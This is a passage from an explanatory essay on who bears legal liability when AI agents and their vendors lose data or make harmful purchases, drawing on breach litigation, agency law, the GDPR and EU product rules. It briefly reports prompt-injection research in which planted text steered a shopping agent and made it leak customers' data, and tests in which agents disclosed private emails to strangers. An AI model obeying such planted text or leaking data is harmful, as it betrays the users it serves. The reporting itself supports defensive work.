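The Philadelphia case is also hard to address with a law about access. Anyone may send a tip to a public website, so the model may not have entered anything without permission. The harm was that investigators might have spent time on a false lead. A rule about entering computers would not cover that harm, whoever courts decide did the entering.

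### Identifiers that lead to an accountable party

One response is to give every agent an identifier that can be traced to a person or company responsible for it. This could be a signed statement attached to each request, with the operator's name and contact details. A user-agent string is a much weaker identifier because a program can set it to any text.

WorkOS's experience is the best argument for the idea. If the agent's requests had identified the researcher, WorkOS could have made contact on October 30, asked for the data to be deleted, and given its customers an accurate explanation in the first notice. If it had also set an alert for unknown agents, it might have received a warning before the bulk copying began. Instead, WorkOS got the explanation only because the researcher read about the incident, recognized it and decided to come forward, when another person might have kept quiet.

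A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, 2026) considers things that the law has treated as persons, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace, but an agent can act without any such person in view. Rajagopalan concludes that making agents legal persons would not solve this, and that the main difficulty is enforcement. An identifier would at least give a court or an injured company somewhere to start. Kolt (2026) applies the law of agency to AI agents and likewise argues that governing them will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

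The main objection to agent identifiers comes from the Amazon case, where Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could keep it out. If large platforms use identifiers to block competitors' agents, agents have a reason to pose as human customers. The PowerBench experiment raised a similar worry. A company could also use identifiers to charge agents more or show them worse offers.

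An identifier that named the user would also threaten her privacy, because websites could track her wherever her agent went, including sites where she would rather not give her name. Naming only the company that operates the agent would avoid much of this problem, but people who run their own agents have no such company to name. For them, a registry could hold the name and release it only after a harmful incident, much as a license plate lets the authorities find a car's owner without displaying the owner's name. Someone would have to run the registry, and a thief who broke into it would learn who owned every agent listed.

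Critics can also point out that criminals would leave out their identifiers or steal someone else's, as the attackers in the Drift case stole tokens. A stolen identifier could direct suspicion at an innocent company, so investigators would still need other evidence. And a website can't reject every visitor without an identifier, because most human visitors would not have one.

These objections are serious for a rule covering every agent on the web, but less so for one covering only organizations that test agents. Such organizations are usually not trying to hide and have no customers whose privacy is at stake. They also control the networks their tests run on, so they could add an identifier to all outgoing traffic at the network level, without relying on the agent. That would not help if an agent found a route around the network's controls, but where it worked, a company like WorkOS could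 find out within minutes whom to call.

However, an identifier would not settle who is legally responsible. Amazon and Perplexity each knew who the other was, yet they argued for most of a year about whose act it was.

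## Who owes a duty to the people whose data was lost

People who lose data in a breach can rarely recover anything from the thief, so they sue the companies that collected, stored or passed on the data. In the United States they usually claim negligence, meaning that a company harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. The main cases so far concern software vendors and cloud services, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. But in both settings, a person gives data to one company and loses it through another that she may never have heard of.

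### What the plaintiffs have to show

A negligence claim requires a duty, a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the person suing. A contract can create obligations between the companies that sign it, but in the calendar example, the employee's clients have no contract with vendor B. If B loses their names and meeting details, the clients have to persuade a court that B owed them a duty.

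A company can owe a duty to people it has no contract with. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to improve an airport building where J'Aire ran a restaurant. The contractor finished late and the restaurant lost business. The California Supreme Court held that the contractor could owe the restaurant a duty without a contract, partly because the work was meant to affect the restaurant and the harm was easy to foresee. In 2019 the same court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover their lost income from the gas company. Unlike the contractor, the gas company had not taken on work meant to affect those businesses in particular. Vendor B looks more like the contractor, since handling people's calendar entries is the service it sells.

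The plaintiffs must also show causation, which means proving that reasonable care by the company would have prevented the harm, and that its failure to take that care is connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold it responsible. This gets harder with each company in the chain, because each can point to another that was closer to the theft.

Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which means a real injury that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages for the false flags, because the bureau had sent only their reports to outside companies. Stolen data is a harder case, since a thief has it but may never use it. The federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts decided in 2023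 that a serious risk of future misuse can be enough if the plaintiffs have also spent time protecting themselves. The type of data also matters, because a stolen Social Security number creates a clearer risk of fraud than the business contacts and price quotes that Huntress lost through Klue.

Most of the rulings below decide a motion to dismiss, in which a company asks the judge to end the case before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they could support a legal claim. If a company loses this motion, no one has yet found that it did anything wrong.

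### MOVEit: four positions in a chain

In May 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, and stole data from many organizations. The resulting suits went to Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts as multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar cases. Law360's *IN RE*, a running list of reports on the litigation, records that Progress and more than 100 other defendants failed in December 2024 to end it on the ground that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

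In July 2025 Burroughs ruled on a set of bellwethers, which are test cases that help both sides judge what the rest are worth. She dismissed some claims but let negligence and several others go ahead against Progress and four groups of companies connected with MOVEit. The litigation sorts the defendants by their distance from the software:

| Position | What the company did | Example |
|---|---|---|
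| Software maker | Wrote the program | Progress |
| Direct user | Ran the program on its own servers, often while working for other companies | PBI |
| Vendor contracting entity (VCE) | Hired a direct user but neither used MOVEit nor had a contract with Progress | TIAA |
| Customer of a VCE (VCEC) | Was one step further from the software | A defendant known in the case as MLIC |

TIAA manages retirement savings. It hired PBI, which searches records to identify members of pension and insurance plans who have died. Savers had dealt only with TIAA, but TIAA sent their details to PBI, which kept them on a server running Progress's software.

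The case against Progress is the most straightforward, because the flaw was in its product. A direct user can argue that it did not know about the flaw, but it ran the server and chose what to keep there. A VCE is in a stronger position, since it had neither the program nor the server. Burroughs still let negligence claims against VCEs continue. She held that ignorance of this particular flaw did not defeat causation if a company had failed to take proper precautions or vet its vendors adequately.

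The main question is whether better vetting by TIAA would have made a difference. Careful vetting might have led PBI to delete old files or add a layer of protection in front of the server, and either could have reduced the loss. This is true even if only the attackers knew about the flaw, in which case no questionnaire TIAA sent to PBI could have uncovered it. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to make it plausible that better vetting would have reduced the loss.

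### What counts as evidence of poor vetting

The limits of this theory became clearer when the plaintiffs asked the VCEs connected with PBI and another vendor, Welltok, for their network diagrams, rules for keeping personal data, lists of security tools and details of earlier breaches. The companies objected that attackers had not broken into their systems. Levenson (2026) largely sided with them in *MDL Order No. 34*.

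The plaintiffs' main argument was that a company that was careless with its own systems had probably been careless about its vendors too. For example, a company with no firewall for its web applications probably hadn't made sure that its vendors had one. Magistrate Judge Levenson, who handles such disputes in the case, considered this too indirect. The best evidence of how the companies vetted their vendors was their vetting records, and the companies did not dispute that the plaintiffs could have those. The request also had no natural limit, because almost any weakness could be a sign of carelessness.

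Levenson also quoted the phrase "negligence in the air" from a 1928 case. A company may be careless in many ways, but negligence law covers only carelessness that contributed to the plaintiff's harm. The request about earlier breaches failed for a similar reason. The plaintiffs argued that a previous breach should have served as a warning. Levenson replied that a company must take reasonable care in choosing and overseeing vendors whether it learned of the risks from its own breach or from a consultant. By that reasoning, a company that lost data through Drift and then again through Klue would not have faced a higher standard the second time, though a company that lost no data through Drift could not plead ignorance of the risk either.

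The VCEs didn't get everything they wanted. They had read Burroughs's ruling as limiting the plaintiffs to one theory, the failure to vet vendors, but Levenson thought it allowed others and treated audits and monitoring after the vendor was hired as part of the question. MLIC's greater distance from MOVEit made no difference to this decision, which covered only what evidence the plaintiffs could demand, not who was liable.

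The same logic could produce a different result for agents. A VCE had sent PBI a copy of its data, so the VCE's own firewall had no effect on the theft. Drift's customers kept their data at Salesforce and gave Drift a token that could open it. The scope they approved for the token, and whether they limited the network addresses from which it would work, therefore affected what the thief could take. Plaintiffs could link those settings directly to the loss, which the MOVEit plaintiffs could not do with network diagrams.

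It is harder to accuse Vercel of vetting Context.ai badly, because Vercel did not know that an employee had connected the agent. A customer suing Vercel would probably have to argue that it should have blocked unreviewed apps or protected the stored keys better. The accusation is also harder to make about company D in the calendar example, because company A never chose D. A court might still ask whether A had found out where vendor B's agent sends data before giving it access.

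### Vendors and platforms without a contract

In December 2020 and January 2021, attackers exploited an older product from Accellion, another maker of file transfer software, and stole files belonging to Accellion's customers. Many of the people named in those files had no dealings with Accellion. In January 2024 a federal court in California decided that Accellion could still owe them a duty.

This is probably the most useful of these decisions for someone who loses data through an AI vendor, because a vendor like Salesloft can't end the case just because the plaintiff was someone else's customer. But it does not bind courts in other states, and the court later limited the classes, the groups of people whose claims it would decide together. Anyone outside a class can usually still sue alone, but few do, because a lawyer would cost much more than most of them could hope to recover.

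The Snowflake cases concern a platform that stores data for other companies. Between April and June 2024, a thief took some of that data. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2024) names AT&T, Ticketmaster, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus among the affected companies, and puts the number of people allegedly affected at more than 500 million. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) counts at least 165 affected organizations and describes the criminals as hacking into Snowflake's systems. But investigators at Mandiant found in 2024 that the thief had signed in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords, and that those accounts did not require a second factor.

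On that account, Snowflake's natural defense is that its customers lost their passwords and chose not to require a second factor. The plaintiffs can reply that Snowflake designed the sign-in system and could have made a second factor compulsory. In late October 2025, Judge Brian Morris in Montana let the cases continue against Snowflake and some of its customers. *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025) reports that negligence and other claims would go ahead against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and LendingTree. Claims under consumer laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts also survived, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025).

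Two further rulings followed the next day. Bloomberg Law reports that parents and students from the Los Angeles school district could pursue negligence and consumer protection claims, and that Snowflake's attempt to dismiss claims by financial institutions largely failed. The students are in much the same position as the savers in the MOVEit cases, because they dealt with the school district rather than Snowflake. The rulings let people who were not Snowflake's customers try to prove that it was careless, but they don't establish that it was.

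Morris also refused requests to send claims to arbitration, a private process that many companies' terms of service require instead of a lawsuit. Someone who never dealt with a platform has usually not agreed to give up her right to sue it, although without a contract she will find it harder to prove that the platform owed her a duty.

### Salesforce and Salesloft

The Drift theft has led to suits against Salesforce, Salesloft and some of the companies that used Drift. In a consolidated federal case, the plaintiffs blame Salesforce for failing to protect personal data that other companies had stored with it. Salesforce says no one breached its platform. It asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court set a hearing for October 29, 2026.

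Salesforce's defense is mainly that it did nothing careless, rather than that it owed no duty. Even if nobody exploited a flaw in its software, a court could ask whether a reasonable platform would have made tokens expire sooner or noticed the bulk copying earlier. The October rulings on Snowflake suggest that a platform can't necessarily end a case early by showing that the thief used a customer's genuine credentials. But those rulings come from another court, and the judge in the Salesforce case does not have to follow them.

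Causation may give the plaintiffs more trouble. Shorter token lifetimes would have made the old Gainsight tokens useless, but they might have done little to stop the Drift attack, because the intruder was inside the vendor's systems and could perhaps have taken fresh tokens. Earlier detection is a more promising argument. The attackers used Drift's tokens for twelve days before Salesforce and Salesloft revoked them, and the intruder at Cloudflare did not copy Cloudflare's support cases until the ninth day. If the plaintiffs could show that a reasonable platform would have noticed within a week, they could argue that Cloudflare's records would have been safe. They would need Salesforce's internal logs to show this, and they are unlikely to get those logs unless the case survives the motion.

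Salesloft is easier to place because it both made and ran Drift, which combines the positions of Progress and PBI, and it held the tokens that the intruder stole. Its customers resemble the VCEs. They can say that the theft began elsewhere, while the plaintiffs can ask why a chat agent needed access to support records. For some plaintiffs the chain was longer. If a Cloudflare customer pasted a password into a support request and a thief later used it, people with accounts at that customer could lose data because of a token held by a vendor three companies away.

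### How much care is reasonable when many companies share a vendor

Once a court finds a duty, it must decide how much care the company should have taken. A well-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless not to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In symbols, this condition is B < P × L, where B is the precaution's cost, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

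The vendor in the earlier example has 700 customers and a 2% yearly risk of a break-in. Suppose a break-in would cause $500,000 of harm to the people in each customer's records, and better security costing $200,000 a year would cut the risk to 1%. The security would prevent an expected 0.01 × 700 × $500,000, or $3.5 million, of harm a year. By Hand's test, the vendor is careless if it does not pay for it.

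Now suppose any one customer could bring about the same improvement by auditing the vendor for $20,000 a year. The audit would prevent only 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000, of expected harm to the people in that customer's own records, so the customer could reasonably decide against it. If all 700 customers made the same decision, nobody would audit the vendor, even though sharing one audit would cost each of them only about $29 a year.

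These figures are invented, and courts seldom have numbers good enough for such a calculation. But this example shows why it matters whether the vendor owes a duty to people outside its contracts. If only the customers owe a duty, each may satisfy it while the vendor remains badly protected. The customers could demand better terms, but a small customer has little bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

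There is also an argument for holding customers responsible, because a vendor may be unable to pay. American Medical Collection Agency, which collected unpaid bills for medical laboratories, went bankrupt in 2019 after a large breach, and patients sued the laboratories that had hired it. A small AI company could leave its customers in the same position. If the vendor caused 80% of the harm and its customer 20%, some states would limit the customer's liability to 20%, while others could make it pay everything if the vendor had no money.

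The strongest objection to wide duties is the scale of the liability they could create. A platform that stores data on 500 million people could face claims far larger than its revenue from the customers involved, even though those customers were partly at fault. It might respond by raising its prices or refusing to connect to small vendors. Courts can limit this liability through causation and standing without ruling that the platform owed no one a duty of care, and the MOVEit litigation has so far gone in that direction.

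### Settlements that leave the question open

Most defendants that lose a motion to dismiss don't go to trial. A trial is expensive and risky for both sides, and a settlement usually lets the company pay without admitting fault. Law360 records six settlements in the MOVEit litigation between August 2024 and April 2026, worth about $31.4 million in total:

| Company | Settlement | People covered, where reported |
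|---|---|---|
| Arietis Health | $2.8 million | |
| National Student Clearinghouse | $9.95 million | |
| Nuance, owned by Microsoft | $8.5 million | More than 1 million |
| Cadence Bank | $5.25 million | |
| A family-owned Nebraska bank | $2.4 million | |
| Bank of America and EY | $2.5 million | Nearly 200,000 |

Before lawyers' fees, the Nuance settlement comes to less than $8.50 per person and the one with Bank of America and EY to about $12.50. Individual payments can be larger because many people never file a claim. It is hard to say whether these amounts are fair, partly because nobody has settled how to value stolen data. The MOVEit plaintiffs wanted to know what the data had been worth to the VCEs. Levenson noted that other courts had considered its price on criminal markets instead, and that none had yet used a market price to measure people's losses. Levenson thought it better to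 find out first whether the companies had any documents on the data's value to them, and leave the legal question for later.

Bank of America settled together with EY, an accounting firm that had used MOVEit while working for the bank. By settling, they avoided a court decision that might have had to divide the fault between EY, which ran the program, and the bank, which hired EY.

A settlement with one company can also end the claims against another. According to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Class Action Settlement*, Neiman Marcus agreed with its customers on the main terms of a settlement on February 1, 2025, almost nine months before Morris ruled on Snowflake's motions. On December 19, 2025, the court dismissed the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring those claims again.

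The US District Court for the District of Montana dismissed the Advance Auto Parts plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake the same day, at both sides' request. Its *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) calls the people giving up their claims "Releasing Parties", a term that suggests a settlement. Neither dismissal required a judge to decide whether Snowflake had owed these people a duty or had been careless.

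Other Snowflake cases continue, and the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) added another involving AT&T. One of them could still reach trial. Until then, a company deciding whether to connect an agent has to rely mainly on rulings about which claims may continue, because few courts have decided how much care it must take.

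## Rules that settle responsibility in advance

In the negligence suits over MOVEit and Snowflake, courts have to decide years after a theft who should have been more careful. Other rules, found in agency law, European data law, product liability law, payment systems and contracts, assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Different rules can make different parties responsible in the same case.

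Suppose a shopper asks an agent from vendor B to buy a bathroom-safe heater for no more than €150. B's agent passes the order to a buying agent run by company D. D's agent pays €140 for a heater that is unsafe in damp rooms. While comparing prices, it also sends the shopper's home address to twenty sellers, though only one needs it. The shopper has lost money and privacy, and the heater could injure her.

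### Agency law: answering for a subagent

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. US judges often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes the case law. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. Apparent authority depends instead on what a third party reasonably believes, and that belief must trace back to something the principal said or did.

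If B were a human broker, it would have no actual authority to buy an unsafe heater. The seller might still be able to hold the shopper to the purchase if she had led the seller to think the broker could buy heaters for her. The Australian law firm Thomson Geer explains that limits a principal keeps to herself don't bind a third party. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the shopper dismissed the broker, a seller who hadn't heard about it could keep relying on the broker's word, much as a cloud service may keep accepting a token after the user has withdrawn her approval.

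If the broker has authority to appoint D and hands it part of the job, D becomes a subagent, and the broker is responsible to the shopper for what D does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that agents normally may not appoint subagents unless the principal has indicated that she agrees or an emergency leaves no time to ask her. If the broker brought in D without authority, it would have broken its own duty. Either way, the shopper could hold the broker responsible without first finding out what happened inside D. She could do so over the address as well as the heater, because an agent must not pass on a principal's confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's.

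Agency law is hard to apply to software because a legal agent must be a person, a category that includes companies and governments but not programs. One solution is to treat company B as the agent and its software as B's tool. But B must have agreed to act on the shopper's behalf and under her control, and it may deny this in its terms of service. Another solution is to treat the software as the shopper's own tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's assistant. The purchase would then be hers, and nobody would owe her an agent's duties.

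A US statute on electronic contracts also leaves the question open. It prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because software made it, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, points out that courts must still decide when an action is attributable.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that the comparison with human agents fails. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, its host, the agent's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The software has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it careful. It also can't reliably tell its principal from a stranger. They cite tests in which agents disclosed 124 emails, with details such as bank accounts and medical records,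 after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.

These are strong reasons not to treat the software as a legal agent, but weaker reasons not to treat company B as one. Unlike the software, B has money and a reputation to lose, and clients of human brokers also depend on staff and suppliers they never see.

Other scholars want to adapt agency law. *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) gives that name to developers, who may influence an agent without its user noticing. For example, a developer could set up a shopping agent to favor retailers that pay the developer a share of their revenue. Lee would rework existing duties, including loyalty, to account for this influence.

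In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, not a set of rules to impose on software. For instance, B could withhold the shopper's address until D's agent had chosen a seller. That would protect her better than a lawsuit afterward, but somebody still has to pay for the harm if the engineering fails.

### European data law: one company can owe the whole amount

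The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with chains of companies more directly. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

An agent vendor can be a controller or a processor. If the shopper's employer had supplied the agent for office purchases and B used the data only as the employer instructed, the employer would be the controller and B its processor. B would become a controller if it also used her orders for its own purposes, such as training its models or advertising. If she signed up privately, B would probably be a controller from the start. The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely private activities, so the shopper would not be a controller, and B decides what its agent collects, how long to keep it and who receives it.

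In the office version of the example, B would need the employer's written authorization before sharing data with D as a subprocessor. This authorization can be general, but B must then tell the employer about each new subprocessor so that it can object. B must also bind D by contract to the same data protection duties. If D fails to meet them, B remains fully liable to the employer. The result resembles the rule on subagents, except that nobody has to decide whether software can be an agent.

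These steps assume that people choose subprocessors in advance. If B's agent picked D while filling the order, B would have broken the rules before D did anything wrong, because the employer would have had no chance to object and D would have signed nothing.

The shopper can claim compensation from any controller or processor responsible for the harm. A processor is responsible only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies are responsible, each owes her the full amount. Suppose a court values the harm at €1,000 and considers B 30% responsible and D 70%. She could collect all €1,000 from B, which could then claim €700 from D. If D had gone bankrupt, B would bear the loss. In some US states, the shopper would bear it instead.

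She would still have to prove that she suffered harm. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR is not enough by itself, but also that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. This makes a case easier to bring than under US standing rules, but she might receive very little compensation for twenty sellers having her address. The GDPR also doesn't cover the €140 she spent on the wrong heater.

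### Product liability: strict, but only for some harms

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for the harm that a defective product causes, even if they were careful. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU* summary, the directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer.

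The directive covers injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. The shopper therefore can't use it to recover the price of the heater. She probably can't use it for the exposure of her address either, because D's agent didn't destroy or corrupt the data. The thefts through Drift, Gainsight and Klue would also fall largely outside the directive, since the attackers copied business records.

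If the heater gave her an electric shock, she could argue that the agents were defective because they did not provide the safety she was entitled to expect. A court can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring a warning on the box, but it can't reduce what B owes her merely because someone else also contributed to the accident. If B and D are both liable, she can claim the full amount from either.

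B can be liable for a defect in D's agent if D's agent counts as a component of B's product and B authorized the connection between them. That seems likely if B's developers chose D, but much less clear if B's agent found D on its own. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, finds the same difficulty in US product law, because the rules on components assume that a manufacturer picks its parts before it sells the product.

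The directive also helps people who can't inspect the software. Once the shopper has made a plausible case, a court can order B to hand over relevant evidence, and if B refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. A vendor that kept no logs might have little to hand over. But a court must also presume a defect if the case is too technically complex to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. B may try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although that would be hard to argue for weaknesses already shown in published tests of agents.

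EU directives generally bind private companies only through national laws, and some countries are late in passing them. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament. Until the bill passes, an Austrian shopper might have to rely on the older rules.

The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Some members of the European Parliament want a new one, including Brando Benifei, who discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in an interview with Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). The parliament's centrist parties disagree about AI liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

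### California's ban on blaming the AI

California took a narrower approach in 2025 with AB 316. The law (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's sponsor called it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

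The law removes one defense but does not create a new right to compensation. The shopper would still need a claim such as negligence or breach of contract. B could still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that D was more at fault. In a chain of companies, the last argument may be the most useful one for B, which can't claim that its own agent acted alone but can still blame another company's agent.

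AB 316 applies to every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, so Srinivasan's objection that it does not specify which of several companies loses the defense seems too harsh. Her stronger point is that the law gives courts no way to divide the blame. To do that, they would need a record of the messages between the agents, and most systems don't keep one.

The word "used" could also affect the shopper. If her agent harmed a seller and the seller sued her, she couldn't defend herself by saying the agent had acted on its own.

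### Payments: what a signature proves about an order

Payment companies are trying to avoid such disputes by recording what the customer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, does this with mandates, which are signed statements about a purchase.

If the shopper is present, the seller prepares a cart that lists the goods, price and delivery details, and signs it as a promise to supply them. The shopper's device then shows her the cart and, if she approves it, signs a cart mandate.

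If she won't be there, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. The mandate describes what she wants and can set limits, such as a maximum price and an expiry time. The agent may buy only within those limits.

In both cases, a separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

If the shopper approved a cart containing the unsafe heater, her signature would be evidence against her, even if she hadn't read the description. If she signed only an intent mandate for a heater that is safe in a bathroom, comparing it with the cart would support her complaint. Software can easily check that €140 is below €150, but checking that a heater is safe in a bathroom requires product information and some judgment.

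A mandate also does not show why B's agent chose D or who else received her address. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells a remedy, notes that a mandate's signature, like a token's, can be valid even when the agent has exceeded its authority.

Shopping agents can also be manipulated before the customer signs. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), researchers built a shopping agent on AP2 and found that planted text could change which products the agent favored and make it reveal customers' data. A customer who approved the resulting cart would be signing a real mandate for a choice that someone else had influenced.

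Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, instead helps a seller tell an approved shopping agent from other automated visitors. The agent signs its requests to the seller's website, and the seller checks the signature with a key from a directory. Each signature is meant for one website and expires quickly, so a thief could not reuse it elsewhere. In the example, the signature would identify D's agent, which contacts the seller, but would not show whether the shopper had agreed to D's involvement.

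Payment law and the card networks' rules, rather than either system, determine who pays when something goes wrong. These laws and rules largely predate agents. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The bank would therefore have to return to the questions of agency law. The shopper let B's agent pay, so she could hardly call a payment by B unauthorized. Whether D had authority is much less certain.

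She could also dispute the charge by claiming that the goods were not what the seller agreed to deliver. This would probably fail unless the listing was misleading, because the seller delivered exactly the heater that D's agent ordered. In the EU, she could usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days, and might lose only the cost of sending the heater back. US law has no general right to cancel like this.

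Customers who give an agent their bank login take a greater risk. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that these customers would bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). US law on electronic transfers gives the bank some support. Its protection against unauthorized transfers generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting them. It is less clear whether the customer is protected if B passes the login to D, because the customer didn't give D access.

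### What vendors' terms leave to the customer

Vendors' contracts often place the risk on the user. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for actions its services took on their instructions. OpenAI's terms that year for consumers outside Europe limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Someone using a free agent could therefore be limited to recovering $100, which might not cover the price of one heater.

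The law limits such terms. B can't contract out of its liability to an injured person under the EU directive, or out of the shopper's rights under the GDPR. Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the important facts. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect. A clause letting B share data with anyone for any purpose would probably not meet that standard.

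The shopper also has no contract with D. A large business customer can negotiate for B to cover losses that B's partners cause, but a consumer usually has to accept the standard terms.

### Government guidance in 2026

Governments have begun to publish guidance on agents, but most of it is about preventing and tracing losses. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users meet their own responsibilities. B could follow this advice by naming an employee who must approve new partners such as D. The framework would not entitle the shopper to compensation if B ignored the advice.

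In the United States, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and has a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. Otsuka and colleagues consider the paper's direction sound but note that it gives no implementation guidance. They also write that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. This is true of laws written specifically for agents, but older laws clearly cover some of the harm agents cause.

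Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would go further for consumers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require consumer agents to have documented, limited and revocable authorization from the user, and to keep records of their actions. Those records could show whether the shopper had allowed B to use D. Under the bill as described there, how losses are divided would still depend on other laws.

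### Where the rules disagree, and where none applies

| Rules | The €140 spent on the wrong heater | The exposed address | An injury from the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | B, if it is her legal agent | B, if it is her legal agent | Possibly B |
| GDPR | Not covered | Any responsible company, for the full amount | Not covered |
| EU product directive | Not covered | Probably not covered | B, D or both, if an agent was defective |
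| AB 316 | No new claim | No new claim | No new claim |
| US card rules | The bank, if the payment was unauthorized; otherwise usually the shopper | Not covered | Not covered |

The rules differ most in how much weight they give the shopper's approval. A signed cart is strong evidence that she authorized the payment, so it helps the bank and the seller. It matters much less under the GDPR, because agreeing to buy a heater doesn't mean she agreed to share her address with twenty sellers. Under the product directive, her approval might reduce her compensation if she had been careless, but a defective agent would still count as defective.

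The GDPR and agency law also differ on when someone has to approve D. The GDPR requires authorization before a processor shares data with a subprocessor, while under agency law it can be enough that the agent reasonably inferred permission from what the principal said. A shopper who told B's agent to "do whatever it takes" might have allowed the agent to bring in D for the purchase, while B still lacked the authorization it needed to share personal data with D.

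These rules leave the largest gap for businesses. If the buyer were a small company that lost €14,000 on a hundred wrong heaters, neither the GDPR nor the product directive would cover the loss, and most consumer payment protections would not apply. The company would have to rely on its contract with B, prove that B was its legal agent, or sue for negligence. Most companies that lost data through AI vendors in 2025 and 2026 are in a similar position.

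Several proposals would make the company that starts a chain responsible for it. Srinivasan suggests that courts could presume the developer of the coordinating agent primarily responsible unless the developer shows otherwise, and wants every handoff between agents recorded. *RAILS* (2026) proposes that both agents sign a new obligation at each handoff, so that an agent's record reflects both its own work and how well it chose its partners. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would assign responsibility for each risk to whoever can best control it. The agent's provider would then be responsible for privacy breaches and for actions the user had not permitted.

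*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) has the simplest rule. At set points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Since software can't pay damages, the company behind it would have to accept the liability. B would then have a reason to investigate D before sending it an order, and the shopper would know whom to ask for her money. B would probably charge more for its agent, or refuse to work with small companies that could not repay it.
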